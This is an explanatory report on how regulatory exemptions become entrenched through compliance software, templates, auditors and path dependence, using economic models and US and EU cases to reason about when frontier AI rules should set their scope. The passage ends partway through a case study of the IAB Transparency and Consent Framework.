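# How early regulatory carve-outs become entrenched through compliance infrastructure, and what this implies for the timing of frontier AI rules

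## What is a regulatory carve-out, and when is it entrenched?

A regulatory carve-out, or exemption, is a provision that leaves a firm, product or activity outside a rule that would otherwise cover it. Lawmakers write carve-outs for many reasons, such as sparing small firms a cost or allowing time to study a problem, and some last far longer than planned. In October 1980, the US Congress temporarily exempted oil and gas drilling waste from federal hazardous waste rules while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied the question. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Identification and listing of hazardous waste*, exempts the waste "until at least 24 months after October 21, 1980", but the exemption remains in place 46 years later.

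The EPA's *Legislative and Regulatory Timeline for Crude Oil and Natural Gas Waste* shows that the agency missed the study's 1983 deadline, sent Congress a three-volume report in December 1987, and concluded in July 1988 that hazardous waste regulation was not warranted. Those dates alone don't establish whether the exemption outlasted its original justification or turned out to be justified.

### Scope, and five ways to fall outside it

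A rule's scope is the set of definitions and thresholds that determine who and what it covers. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) separates scope from a rule's other parts, mainly the command (what covered firms must do) and the conditions under which the command applies. Lawmakers can define scope by line of business, size or age, and can use any of these to leave someone out.

A limit on a rule's scope is a carve-out only if the rule's purpose extends to what is left out. A rule on car brakes doesn't exempt banks from holding capital, for example, because its purpose has nothing to do with bank capital. A carve-out applies automatically to everyone who meets its terms, whereas an agency grants a waiver to one applicant at a time, after the rule exists.

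Exemptions are an ordinary part of lawmaking. Coglianese and colleagues analyzed the main sources of US federal law by computer and found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. The count includes waivers as well as carve-outs and doesn't measure how much any single exemption allows, but it suggests that a rule's exemptions deserve about as much attention as its obligations.

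Carve-outs come in five kinds, and Coglianese and colleagues supply an example of each.

| Kind | What sets the boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity or category | What the firm does or makes | In 2005 Congress exempted the fluids used in fracking for natural gas from the Safe Drinking Water Act |
| Size threshold | A number, such as headcount or revenue | The Affordable Care Act's duty to provide health insurance starts at 50 full-time employees |
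| Date (grandfathering) | Whether the thing existed when the rule began | The Clean Air Act of 1970 applied some pollution limits only to new or significantly modified plants |
| Deferral | A later start date for some of those covered | In 2018 the EPA extended the deadlines in its rule on coal ash disposal |
| Interpretation | How an agency reads or enforces a statute that grants no exemption itself | In 1973 the EPA exempted ships from water pollution requirements |

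Provisions often combine these types. The drilling waste exemption is defined by activity, but Congress framed it as a deferral. Congress set a minimum length but no maximum, because the exemption would end only once the EPA had issued regulations. A sunset clause would instead have ended the exemption on a fixed date unless lawmakers renewed it.

Carve-outs made by interpretation are the hardest to spot, because there may be no sentence that states them. The EPA forbids hospital staff to flush drugs that count as hazardous waste. Most drugs don't count, so staff can still flush them, which a reader of the rule could easily miss.

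*Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber 2011) shows that grandfathering can end in different ways or not at all. The owner of an old lawnmower can run it until it wears out, whatever the standard for new ones. Old coal plants kept their exemption until their owners modified them. Owners of old underground fuel tanks had to upgrade or close them by December 22, 1998. If the aim is for the exemption to end, the coal plant design is the weakest, because the owners who benefit from the exemption also decide whether to modify their plants. A fixed date is harder to avoid, though Huber notes that firms then lobby for a late one, and that a missed deadline makes the next one less believable.

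### Compliance infrastructure

Once a rule is in force, firms need to work out what it requires and show that they have complied. Compliance infrastructure is everything they use to do this, including software that tracks obligations and produces reports, policy and notice templates, technical standards that turn a vague duty into a checklist, audits, contract clauses that pass duties on to suppliers, in-house compliance staff, and outside lawyers and consultants.

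Nearly every item on that list depends first on whether the rule applies. For example, a payroll program built for the Affordable Care Act's 50-employee threshold would have to count full-time staff and compare the total with 50, and an adviser to a firm of 45 would start from the same threshold. If Congress lowered it to 30, somebody would have to rewrite the program, and many firms that had never bought such software or advice would need it. Some of the money already spent would be sunk investment, meaning money or effort that was spent in reliance on a rule and can't be recovered if the rule changes.

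Huber comes close to this idea in explaining why US law regulates new diesel trucks strictly and old ones hardly at all. He argues that as firms and governments make investments "both tangible and intangible" that rely on the current structure of the Clean Air Act, changing that structure becomes more expensive and so less likely. He doesn't single out software or advisers, and it is an open question whether they matter much compared with larger investments, such as the trucks themselves.

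### Survival isn't entrenchment

An exemption's age is little evidence that it is entrenched. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) uses the example of the law against homicide, which has lasted a very long time but which nobody thinks of as entrenched, because people still want it. A policy that persists because voters still prefer it is a sign of democracy working normally.

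Some exemptions survive because the case for them still holds. It usually costs less to build pollution controls into a new factory than to add them to an old one, and companies and individuals need time to comply when a rule changes. Huber asks readers to imagine a law requiring every car on the road to meet the current year's emissions standard by next January. These are legitimate arguments for exemptions, though Huber thinks lawmakers often grant far more relief than they support.

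Other exemptions survive because nobody reviews them. The 1973 exemption for ships seems to have begun with similar inattention. An EPA official later explained that the agency had thought ships "not an important area to deal with". Ships then discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades and brought in the zebra mussel, which clogs drainage pipes and causes millions of dollars of damage a year.

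A carve-out is entrenched when it survives because being in place has made it harder to remove, and not only because there are still good reasons for it. The exemption must have changed either what people want and have the power to defend, or what it would cost to end it. The standard example is the Clean Air Act's treatment of existing coal plants. Levinson and Sachs describe a casual decision by Congress that created a powerful interest group, which then obstructed later pollution and climate measures.

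Entrenchment can happen unintentionally, and the original motive makes no difference to a firm or regulator stuck with the result. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security so that opponents could not repeal it, but Levinson and Sachs think the US tax deduction for mortgage interest gained equally stubborn defenders by accident.

### A test, and why it is hard to apply

The test has two parts. Would lawmakers starting afresh today enact the exemption? If not, what stops its removal?

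"Afresh" has to mean with today's knowledge, but setting aside whatever the exemption itself caused. Suppose an exemption for old machines leads firms to keep repairing them for thirty years. Lawmakers looking at factories full of old machines might sensibly exempt them again, since scrapping them all at once would be ruinous. They might refuse if nobody had yet relied on the exemption. An exemption is entrenched when the best reason for keeping it is a product of the exemption itself, even if keeping it is now the right decision.

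Levinson and Sachs define entrenchment more narrowly. They take people's present preferences as given, however those formed, and count only obstacles that keep a present majority from getting its way, such as a well-organized lobby. The machine example might not meet their definition, because a majority might prefer to leave the machines alone. The wider definition suits questions about compliance infrastructure, which would act largely by raising the cost of change, but it also takes in more cases, including some that few people would find objectionable.

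The second part of the test requires an obstacle that the exemption helped to create: an interest group that grew under it, investments that relied on it, or other laws that assumed it would remain. The general difficulty of passing a law in the United States doesn't show that a particular exemption is entrenched, because it protects every existing provision alike. Two chambers and a president have to agree, and a minority in the Senate can often block a vote. Levinson and Sachs mention a useful yardstick, which is whether the arrangement is harder to change now than it was to create.

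In practice both parts are hard to answer. Nobody can observe what lawmakers would choose if they started afresh, so an analyst has to guess from evidence such as newer laws on similar subjects or a neighboring jurisdiction's choices. An official review can be unreliable evidence, as the drilling waste case shows. The EPA reviewed the exemption and decided against hazardous waste regulation in 1988, but by then the industry had spent eight more years handling its waste outside those rules. The exemption had helped create the reason for keeping it if the expense of moving a working industry under stricter rules influenced the decision, but it was not entrenched if the agency simply found that the waste didn't need such strict treatment.

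A lack of debate about an exemption is just as hard to interpret, because people may be avoiding the subject rather than overlooking it. Huber found that policymakers had scarcely considered regulating trucks already on the road, and he found no sign of a debate in the public record. His explanation is that thousands of small trucking companies on thin margins could not have paid for new or refitted engines, and that politicians avoid measures likely to put people out of work even when nobody lobbies them.

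Levinson and Sachs raise a more basic worry about their own subject. Almost every political decision narrows the choices of whoever comes next, so if entrenchment means only that the past constrains the present, the term is too broad to explain anything. The best safeguard is to require a mechanism, so that an exemption counts as entrenched only if we can identify who or what now blocks its removal and how the exemption put them in that position.

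### Path dependence

The wider idea here is path dependence, in which an early choice changes the costs of later ones, so the outcome depends on the starting point. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) complains that scholars often use the phrase to mean little more than "history matters". He prefers a narrower sense, in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely because the cost of switching to an alternative keeps rising. He borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's image of a tree climber, who can change branches, and must if hers dies, but tends to follow the one she started on. For regulation, this means that timing matters, since a small push early on can do what a large one cannot do later. It also means that the outcome need not be the best one available, because an option that lawmakers passed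 over at the start might have worked better in the long run.

### The claim and its mirror image

For a new law, this would mean that people build software, templates, audits and advice around its first boundaries. Moving a boundary would then require redoing that work, so the boundary would not move, and whatever the first version left out would stay excluded even after the reason for excluding it had gone.

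This argument combines two claims, that exemptions entrench themselves and that compliance infrastructure is an important part of how they do it. Someone could accept the first and doubt the second. The coal plants support the first but do little to support the second, because their owners were saving money on pollution controls and so already had a reason to defend the exemption. Exempt firms also have little reason to buy compliance services. If the infrastructure protects their exemption, it must do so mostly through the firms the rule does cover, the vendors and advisers who serve them, and the officials who run the system.

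By the same reasoning, infrastructure built around a duty should make that duty hard to repeal. A company that has already paid to comply loses less from keeping the rule than it once would have, and may want its competitors to bear the cost as well. Levinson and Sachs imagine a political coalition that wants its climate policy to survive the next election. One option is to create tradeable emissions permits, so that businesses with a stake in the system will form and defend it. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), a critique of a theory of landmark statutes, holds that a theory of entrenchment must also account for the administrative apparatus built to carry out such laws.

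Both versions matter for rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and their developers) because lawmakers are still setting the initial scope of those rules, which may be hard to widen or narrow later. It isn't obvious which side the compliance industry would take. It sells to the firms a rule covers, so its clearest interest is in more duties for more firms, and it might oppose a wider scope only where the change would make its existing products obsolete.

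## Why would an exemption outlast the reason for it?

The usual answer, that the people who benefit from an exemption lobby to keep it, is "seriously incomplete" according to Coate and Morris (1995) in *Policy Persistence*. If farmers can organize well enough to defend a subsidy, they could presumably have organized well enough to win it. They would then have the subsidy today even if no earlier legislature had granted it, so the earlier grant wouldn't explain why it exists now.

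The objection also applies to exemptions. If the oil industry is strong enough to keep the hazardous waste rules from covering drilling waste, it may also be strong enough to win the same exemption from today's Congress if none existed. The exemption would then be evidence of the industry's strength, not of entrenchment.

### A model in which history matters

Coate and Morris suggest that people respond to a policy by investing to benefit from it, which makes them willing to pay more to keep it. Their model has two periods and one firm, which can operate in sector A or sector B. A policymaker may adopt a policy that raises profits in B. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

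| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π_A | Profit per period in A | 10 |
| π_B(1) | Profit per period in B with the policy | 14 |
| π_B(0) | Profit per period in B without the policy | 6 |
| s | Cost of switching sectors, in either direction | 2 |
| C | Cost of the policy to citizens per period, if the firm is in B | 10 |
| γ | Social wealth the policymaker will give up for one more unit of personal consumption | Varies |

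With these values, the firm gains by moving to B if the policy is in place (14 − 2 > 10) and by leaving B if it isn't (10 − 2 > 6). The values make the policy wasteful by design, because it costs citizens 10 and adds only 8 to the profits of a firm in B.

The policymaker cares about personal consumption and about society's wealth, meaning the firm's profit minus the citizens' costs. The firm can offer a contribution that it pays only if the policymaker adopts the policy. The smallest offer that works is the loss of social wealth divided by γ, the weight the policymaker puts on personal consumption relative to society's wealth. A policymaker with a higher γ is therefore cheaper to influence.

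If the firm begins the second period in A, it stays there without the policy and earns 10. With the policy it moves and earns 14 − 2 = 12, so it would pay up to 2 for the policy. Society's wealth would fall from 10 to 14 − 2 − 10 = 2, a loss of 8, so the firm must offer 8/γ.

Suppose the firm begins the second period in B. With the policy, it stays and earns 14. Without the policy, it goes back to A and earns 10 − 2 = 8, so it would pay up to 6 for the policy. Society's wealth would be 14 − 10 = 4 with the policy and 8 without it, a loss of 4, so the firm needs to offer only 4/γ.

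In general, a firm in A will pay up to π_B(1) − s − π_A for the policy, and a firm in B up to π_B(1) + s − π_A. The gap is 2s, or 4 in the example. Half of it arises because the firm in A would still have to pay the switching cost to get the benefit, while the firm in B has already paid it. The other half arises because the firm in B would have to pay to leave if the policy ended. The firm in B ignores what it already spent on moving and considers only future profits and costs, so the gap does not depend on the sunk cost fallacy.

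The firm in A gets the policy if 2 > 8/γ, that is, if γ > 4. The firm in B gets it if 6 > 4/γ, that is, if γ > 2/3. So for any γ between 2/3 and 4, the policymaker adopts the policy only if the firm has already moved. At γ = 2, for example, a firm in A would have to offer 4 for a policy worth 2 to it, while a firm in B could offer 2 for a policy worth 6 to it.

The policy in the first period determines where the firm is in the second. Take a firm that starts in A. If the policy is in place in the first period, the firm earns 12 and then 14 − 4/γ by moving, against 20 for staying in A throughout, so it moves whenever γ is above 2/3. If there is no policy in the first period, it earns only 4 and then 14 − 4/γ by moving, which is always less than 20, so it stays. This answers the objection, because the same firm, with the same lobbying skill and the same policymaker, ends up with the policy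 in one history and without it in the other.

The link depends entirely on the switching cost, s. If s = 0, a firm in either sector would pay up to 4 and must offer 6/γ, so its location makes no difference. As s rises, the firm's existing location determines the outcome for a wider range of policymakers.

| Switching cost s | A firm in A wins the policy if γ is above | A firm in B keeps the policy if γ is above |
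|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.43 |

History also stops mattering at either extreme of γ. A policymaker who cares only about social wealth never adopts the policy in the second period, and one who cares only about contributions always does. The model is about politicians who care about both and can be swayed by large enough contributions.

### Building a business around an exemption

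To apply this to exemptions, suppose a rule requires safety tests for every industrial chemical except those made in small batches. Lawmakers add the exception because there are too few testing laboratories at first. A manufacturer that makes one chemical in bulk (sector A) can rebuild its plant, at cost s, to make many chemicals in small batches (sector B). Small batches are profitable while exempt but unprofitable if each needs its own test. C is the harm that untested chemicals do to the public.

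A few years later there are plenty of laboratories, so the reason for the exemption has gone. But the manufacturer has rebuilt its plant, and will now fight to keep an exemption it would not have paid to obtain. Software, templates and advisers suited to the exempt way of working could add to the cost of switching back. Spending on things that would be just as useful in either kind of plant, such as a warehouse, doesn't count toward s.

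Under Coate and Morris's assumptions, ending the policy always raises social wealth, even after the firm has moved, though in the numerical example the gain shrinks from 8 to 4. With the old machines described earlier, by contrast, keeping the exemption had become the right decision. Real exemptions could be of either sort, and someone who wants to end one would need to know which.

Exempting what already exists, as the Clean Air Act did with old coal plants, corresponds to a firm that starts out in B. The exemption removes the firm's reason to leave. Suppose the policymaker refuses the policy in the first period. With the numbers above, the firm leaves B if γ is below 2. If γ is 2 or more, it stays and accepts a profit of 6 for one period because it expects to win the policy back in the next. So a temporary refusal can have a permanent effect, but only if firms don't think they can wait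 it out.

Coate and Morris make a related point about lenders such as the World Bank, which give loans on condition that a government drops a harmful policy. The policy may not return even after the money has arrived, because if the firms it favored have since moved into other business, they may no longer find it worthwhile to lobby for it.

Lawmakers who understand how exemptions become entrenched may become too cautious. A legislator might vote against an exemption that would benefit everyone for a year or two, correctly believing that it would never end. Coate and Morris call this a political failure, since the political system can't deliver a temporary policy that would make everyone better off. A list of long-lived exemptions would not reveal this harm, because the rejected exemptions would not be on it.

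### Where the model is fragile

The most important assumption is that only the firm can lobby, and Coate and Morris concede that their theory "critically depends" on it. They reason that the policy costs each citizen too little to be worth organizing against. If citizens could bid as well, they would pay up to 10 to stop a policy worth at most 6 to the firm, and the policymaker would never adopt it. This suggests that exemptions should last longest where the harm is spread thinly over people who don't know one another, and should be more vulnerable where it falls on a few large organizations, such as competitors that the rule does cover.

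The effect also depends on the policymaker's preferences staying the same. If voters see a politician grant a wasteful exemption, they might replace them with someone harder to influence, and the effect could disappear.

Assuming a single firm is also a simplification. If thousands of small firms share an exemption, each would prefer that the others pay to defend it. The model with many firms has some outcomes where they defend it and others where they fail to. However, Coate and Morris mention an informal argument that beneficiaries can organize more easily once a policy is in place, because they can see who else benefits. Past adoption would then help a policy last even where nobody has invested anything.

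### Other explanations

*The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), by the economist Gordon Tullock, is about why people fight for privileges that don't seem to be making them rich. Tullock argues that the first recipients of a privilege take the whole gain, because later owners pay a price that includes its future value.

Suppose a taxi license brings in an extra $10,000 a year because the city issues few of them. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the license would sell for about $200,000. The buyer then earns the same 5 percent as any other investor, but would lose the full $200,000 if the city opened the trade to everyone. The person who got the license for free may have already sold it and retired. New York's taxi licenses, called medallions, rose in value by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, according to the Manhattan Institute, and one sold for $1.26 million. Ride-hailing apps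 later brought prices down sharply.

Ending a privilege can hurt its current holders even if the privilege can't be bought or sold. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, gives the example of the first state university in South Carolina. Its earliest students gained because degrees were scarce. Enrollment then grew until students were no better off than if they had gone straight to work. Closing the university would still have hurt whoever was enrolled at the time.

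The trap explains why ending a privilege hurts people who never profited from it, and why lawmakers might hesitate to do so. But it only partly answers Coate and Morris's objection. A $200,000 license should be worth as much to get as to keep, so the current owner should lobby no harder than a would-be owner. Something else has to favor the current owner, such as public sympathy for buyers who paid in good faith.

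Loss aversion could keep an exemption in place after the reason for it has gone. Psychologists have found that people tend to mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it. The holders of an exemption may see its removal as the loss of something they are entitled to, and fight harder to keep it than they would have fought to obtain it. This could happen even if they had made no investments that depend on the exemption. Coate and Morris find this explanation plausible in some cases, but object that it's hard to say in general what people will regard as the status quo. A firm with a five-year exemption might think of itself as exempt, or as a firm that will have to comply in five years, and the theory gives opposite results in the two cases.

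Uncertainty can protect an exemption even when most people would be better off without it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows this with a simple vote. Of 100 voters, 60 work in a sector that a reform would shrink and 40 in a sector that it would expand. All 40 would gain 0.2 each. So would 20 of the 60, who would do well by changing sectors, while the other 40 would lose 0.2 each. With full information, the reform passes by 60 votes to 40. But nobody in the shrinking sector knows who those 20 are. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an average loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote no.

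Uncertainty can also lead voters to make the opposite mistake and approve a reform that most of them come to regret. But once they see how they fare under it, they can vote to repeal it. If they reject a reform, they don't find out how they would have fared, so they go on rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik point to the trade reforms of South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, which authoritarian governments imposed against the wishes of business. Business later became the reforms' strongest defender. This pattern fits the theory, but four cases in which governments could ignore opposition are a narrow test of it.

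Ciccone disputes the general conclusion in a 2004 reply, also titled *Resistance to Reform*. Workers who change sectors after a reform have a reason to defend it, partly because they have already paid the cost of moving. Uncertainty can therefore produce a lasting reform that would never have passed if everyone had known their own prospects. Ciccone notes that this is Coate and Morris's mechanism working in favor of change. Removing an exemption, like granting one, can create people who defend the decision.

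A policy can continue even after everyone agrees that it must end. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, studied governments that allowed large deficits and high inflation to continue long after it was clear that they would have to raise taxes. They describe the delay as a war of attrition, in which each group wants another to bear most of the tax and so waits for the others to give in. A group concedes when the cost of holding out a little longer equals the chance that a rival is about to concede, multiplied by what the group would gain if that happened.

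The groups don't delay if they would share the burden equally, because nobody gains by waiting. They also don't delay if everyone knows which group suffers most from waiting, since that group gives in at once. Delay is longer when the burden will fall unevenly and when institutions soften the pain of waiting. For example, linking wages to prices makes inflation easier to live with, and so can prolong it. The groups often agree on terms that someone had already rejected. Raymond Poincaré's French program, which succeeded in 1926, was much like one he had proposed in 1924.

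Alesina and Drazen think the argument covers any policy change that strongly affects who gets what, which would include ending an exemption. Exempt firms, their customers and taxpayers might agree that a gap should close but disagree about who pays for the upgrades. Waivers, extensions and voluntary codes would then make the gap tolerable, as wage indexation does with inflation. But Coate and Morris point out that this account relies on a built-in advantage for the status quo, because groups must agree before a policy can change. That advantage protects every existing rule, so a war of attrition counts as entrenchment only if the exemption helped to create one of the sides or made it easier for that side to hold out.

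### When adaptation spreads beyond the exempt firms

Pierson's account of path dependence is broader because it covers everyone who adjusts to an arrangement, not just its beneficiaries. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls rises from one half to two thirds. Once there are 500 balls of each color, another red ball raises the share by only 0.05 percentage points. The final mixture could be almost anything, and the early draws largely determine it.

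Pierson takes from the economist W. Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern in technology, and argues that they are common in politics:

- Set-up costs are high, so people want to stick with what they have already set up.
- People get better at using a system the longer they use it.
- A system is worth more to each user when others use it too.
- People try to pick the option that they expect others to pick.

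An exemption could outlast its reason because people come to rely on where the rule draws its boundary. Lawyers learn the definition, trading partners write it into contracts, and a second legislature copies it because firms already know it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that markets usually avoid lock-in, because investors can profit by backing a technology early if it is better in the long run. Pierson answers that politics lacks this remedy. Nobody can patent a better institution and collect the returns, and a badly designed agency rarely loses customers to a rival. Politicians also tend to think no further than the next election, and the rules for changing laws usually favor whatever is already in place.

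These are good reasons to expect lock-in, but they make the theory hard to refute. Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that the concept has grown to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to see increasing returns.

### Telling the explanations apart

An exemption that has lasted forty years is consistent with all of these accounts. They differ in where they predict the strongest resistance and what they predict will weaken it.

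| Account | Removal should be hardest when | Removal should get easier if |
|---|---|---|
| Coate and Morris | Firms have made large investments that pay off only under the exemption | Those investments wear out |
| Tullock | Current owners paid for the exemption in the price of a license or plant | Someone compensates them |
| Loss aversion | Holders regard the exemption as a right | Holders have always regarded it as temporary |
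| Fernandez and Rodrik | Firms can't tell how they would fare without it | A trial, or another country's experience, shows them |
| Alesina and Drazen | One group would bear most of the cost of ending it | The groups agree to split the cost |
| Pierson | Many people outside the exempt group have adapted to it | Lawmakers act before adaptation spreads |

The timing of resistance can separate some of these explanations. If firms fight hard for an exemption in its first months, before they have had time to rebuild anything, loss aversion is a better explanation than investment. Resistance that grows over the years points to Coate and Morris or to Pierson. Resistance from the exempt firms themselves would suggest Coate and Morris, while resistance from the people around them who would have to redo their work would suggest Pierson.

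## How do compliance software, templates and advisers fix a rule's scope?

If Pierson is right, an exemption can last because people outside the exempt group have organized their work around it. Compliance infrastructure would entrench an exemption in several steps. Someone turns a definition into a question on a form, and other firms copy the form. Auditors design services for the firms that the form identifies as covered. Judges and officials look to common practice when they interpret the law, and economists estimate the cost of covering everyone else. Researchers have studied some of these steps closely and others hardly at all.

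### A definition becomes a question

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, puts its duties on organizations that handle personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A large firm can't ask a lawyer to apply that definition to every new project, so it uses an intake form. Suppose a shopping center wants to count visitors by the identifiers that their phones broadcast. The form's first question is whether the project will collect personal data "such as names, addresses or phone numbers". The project manager ticks "no", and the software closes the request. A lawyer might well have ticked "yes", because a phone's identifier can be traced to its owner. By choosing those three examples, whoever wrote the form narrowed how the firm applied the law to every project that went through it.

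In "Technologies of Compliance" (2010), the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger examines the automated systems that financial firms use to manage risk. According to Caroline Bradley's 2009 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he argues that programmers can't code a law without deciding what it means. Regulators often choose broad principles over detailed rules, but the software turns those principles into rules. Managers may not fully understand these rules, and regulators don't see them being written. Bamberger was writing about risk management, but programmers could interpret a scope clause in the same way.

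Widely used compliance software spreads one interpretation of a rule to its users. For example, employees of Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, had to choose among possible interpretations of the US income tax code, and millions of users now adopt those choices without seeing them (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022).

The law professor Ari Ezra Waldman found similar habits among companies that sell privacy software. In his ProMarket essay *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance, We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, he mentions a firm with 13 employees, none of them lawyers, that advertised a product for complying with any data law. Almost 72 percent of the vendors presented their products at some point as achieving general GDPR compliance, though most of the products met at best two or three of the GDPR's many requirements.

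Lawyers, like software, interpret the law out of the regulator's sight, and a lawyer advising by phone may tell two clients different things. Code at least gives everyone the same answer and can be tested. Lawyers and programmers can also write it together. Communications of the ACM has reported on Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux developed at the French research institute INRIA so that both professions could read the result. The Computing Research Association's *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) proposes keeping the written regulation authoritative and treating any coded version as an aid. Bamberger similarly proposed more transparency, regulators with more technical skill, and room for human judgment. These remedies would help when a form is badly worded, but would do little when a manager misreads a clear one.

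### "Out of scope" leaves nothing to check

When the answer to the first question is yes, the software opens more tasks, such as a record of the data, a risk assessment and a supplier contract. When the answer is no, it stops. After a few years the firm has a file on each project it treated as covered and nothing on the rest. A regulator can find mistakes in the files, but to find a mistake about scope it would have to look for projects that nobody listed.

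Firms have mixed reasons to fill the gap themselves. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020), eleven of thirteen compliance professionals asked about record-keeping agreed with one executive's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". A note explaining why a project fell outside the law could show good faith, but it could also show that the firm had noticed a doubtful point and settled it in its own favor.

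Regulators can ask firms to record why they concluded that a rule doesn't apply to them. European data protection authorities, for instance, advise firms to write down why they decided they didn't need a data protection officer. This takes little work and lets somebody review a decision that would otherwise go unseen.

### Firms copy one another's boundaries

Few firms design their forms from scratch. At industry conferences, Waldman watched privacy staff trade checklists and recommendations, which he offers as one reason compliance programs look so alike. A firm that copies a checklist also copies its author's view of what the law covers. The copied material often fits the firm poorly. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that firms increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines not tailored to their products.

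Lawmakers may also copy existing laws. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Waldman notes that US policymakers had introduced more than fifty proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in three years, and that most combined the same individual rights with the same kind of internal compliance. Waldman attributes this similarity partly to the everyday practice of compliance, and thinks the usual explanation, that policymakers were imitating the GDPR and California's privacy law, is incomplete. Imitation alone is hard to rule out, though, since a legislator in a hurry will naturally start from an existing law. The proposals also resemble each other in what covered firms must do, which doesn't by itself show that exemptions spread the same way.

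Contracts can extend a rule's duties to companies outside its scope. Under the GDPR, a company that hires a supplier to process personal data must bind that supplier by contract, and large customers often demand more than the law does. A small supplier that a statute exempts may then have to comply anyway to keep the customer, under a contract template that copies the law's definitions but not its exemption.

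### Auditors work from the client's description

Audit and certification firms design their products for companies that have to prove compliance, so nobody works out how to sensibly audit an exempt company.

The client also influences what the auditor looks at. A 2011 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator, required Google to have an independent assessor review its privacy program roughly every two years. Waldman examined a redacted version of the first report and found that its evidence consisted almost entirely of Google's own answers and description of the program. He criticizes such assessments as weak, but they can also affect scope, because an assessor who starts from management's description is unlikely to discover a product that management left out.

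### Judges and regulators borrow from industry

The best evidence on this step comes from US employment law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which the organizations a law regulates end up supplying its content. In Waldman's summary, the process starts with a vague law, such as the ban on workplace discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Personnel staff and lawyers treat the law as a lawsuit risk. They set up policies, diversity offices and complaint procedures, which spread from firm to firm, and employees' disputes go through those procedures instead of the courts. When a case does reach a judge, the judge may mention the procedures, treat them as relevant evidence, or even accept their existence as proof that the employer didn't discriminate.

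Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures over the period, and were most likely to do so when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on something unobservable inside the organization. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used logistic regression on opinions from the same period and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the structures without examining them.

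The second result has another possible explanation. A judge may rule for the employer because the employee's evidence is thin and mention the complaint procedure as a further reason, which would produce much the same data. A regression can adjust for case features that researchers can record, but the strength of the evidence is hard to recover from the opinion that rejected it. Some deference may also be right because, as Waldman acknowledges, some complaint procedures work. Another objection concerns the theory's claim that compliance structures change people's shared beliefs about what the law is, or their "legal consciousness". Susan Silbey, who helped to develop that concept, later called it "conceptually tortured" and recommended abandoning it.

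The larger limitation for this report is that the law already covered the employers Edelman studied. The judges she studied deferred on whether a firm had complied, not on whether the law applied to it. Waldman's examples from privacy law don't address who a rule covers either. The FTC has measured companies' encryption against industry standards, and in a 2000 case it cited a privacy seal from a private certifier. In 2014 it sued that certifier for skipping annual checks it had promised to make.

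Waldman's account of privacy law has critics. Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading chief privacy officers and concluded that they treated legal rules as a minimum and saw themselves as stewards of customers' data. Margot Kaminski argues that official guidance clarifies the GDPR's vague terms over time, and Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog think lawyers can piece together what the FTC expects from its past settlements. Waldman answers that the FTC brings only about ten privacy cases a year, so companies can settle on an interpretation and spread it before any court rules. He also conceded in 2020 that it was too early to judge how far this process had gone in privacy law. Both sides depend heavily on interviews with people willing to talk, and both accounts could be true of some firms.

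### Exempt firms look expensive to cover

The last step feeds back into the first. Suppose that, years later, officials consider removing an exemption that covers 10,000 firms (an invented figure) and ask those firms what compliance would cost. The firms have no software, templates or trained staff, so they estimate the cost of doing the work by hand.

| | Estimate from exempt firms | Cost once vendors adapt |
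|---|---|---|
| Cost per firm | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| One-time cost of adapting the software | None | $5 million |
| Total | $200 million | $45 million |

If the public benefit were worth $100 million, the change would fail a cost-benefit test under the first estimate and pass easily under the second. The exemption would have survived because it kept anyone from building the tools that would have made it cheap to end.

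This step rests on arithmetic rather than a study, and a careful economist could avoid the error by asking firms that the rule already covers. The burden on small firms may also really be higher, since a fixed cost takes up more of a small budget. The opposite error is possible too. If a typical privacy tool handles only two or three of the GDPR's duties, as Waldman reports, its price understates the cost of complying.

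### A case: the Transparency and Consent Framework

Online advertising offers a clear example of a tool that created an exemption. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, released the Transparency and Consent Framework in April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Belgian Market Court upholds €250,000 fine against IAB for GDPR violations* (2025), describes the framework as a voluntary standard for obtaining and managing users' consent, particularly in the instant auctions that decide which advertisement a visitor sees.

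When a visitor to a website clicks through a consent banner, software called a consent management platform records the choices and encodes them as a short string of characters, the Transparency and Consent String. The string goes to advertising companies so that they know what the visitor accepted or refused. SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* (2025) explains that the software also puts a cookie on the visitor's device, and that anyone who combines the cookie with the string can link both to the visitor's IP address, which was the decisive point in the case.

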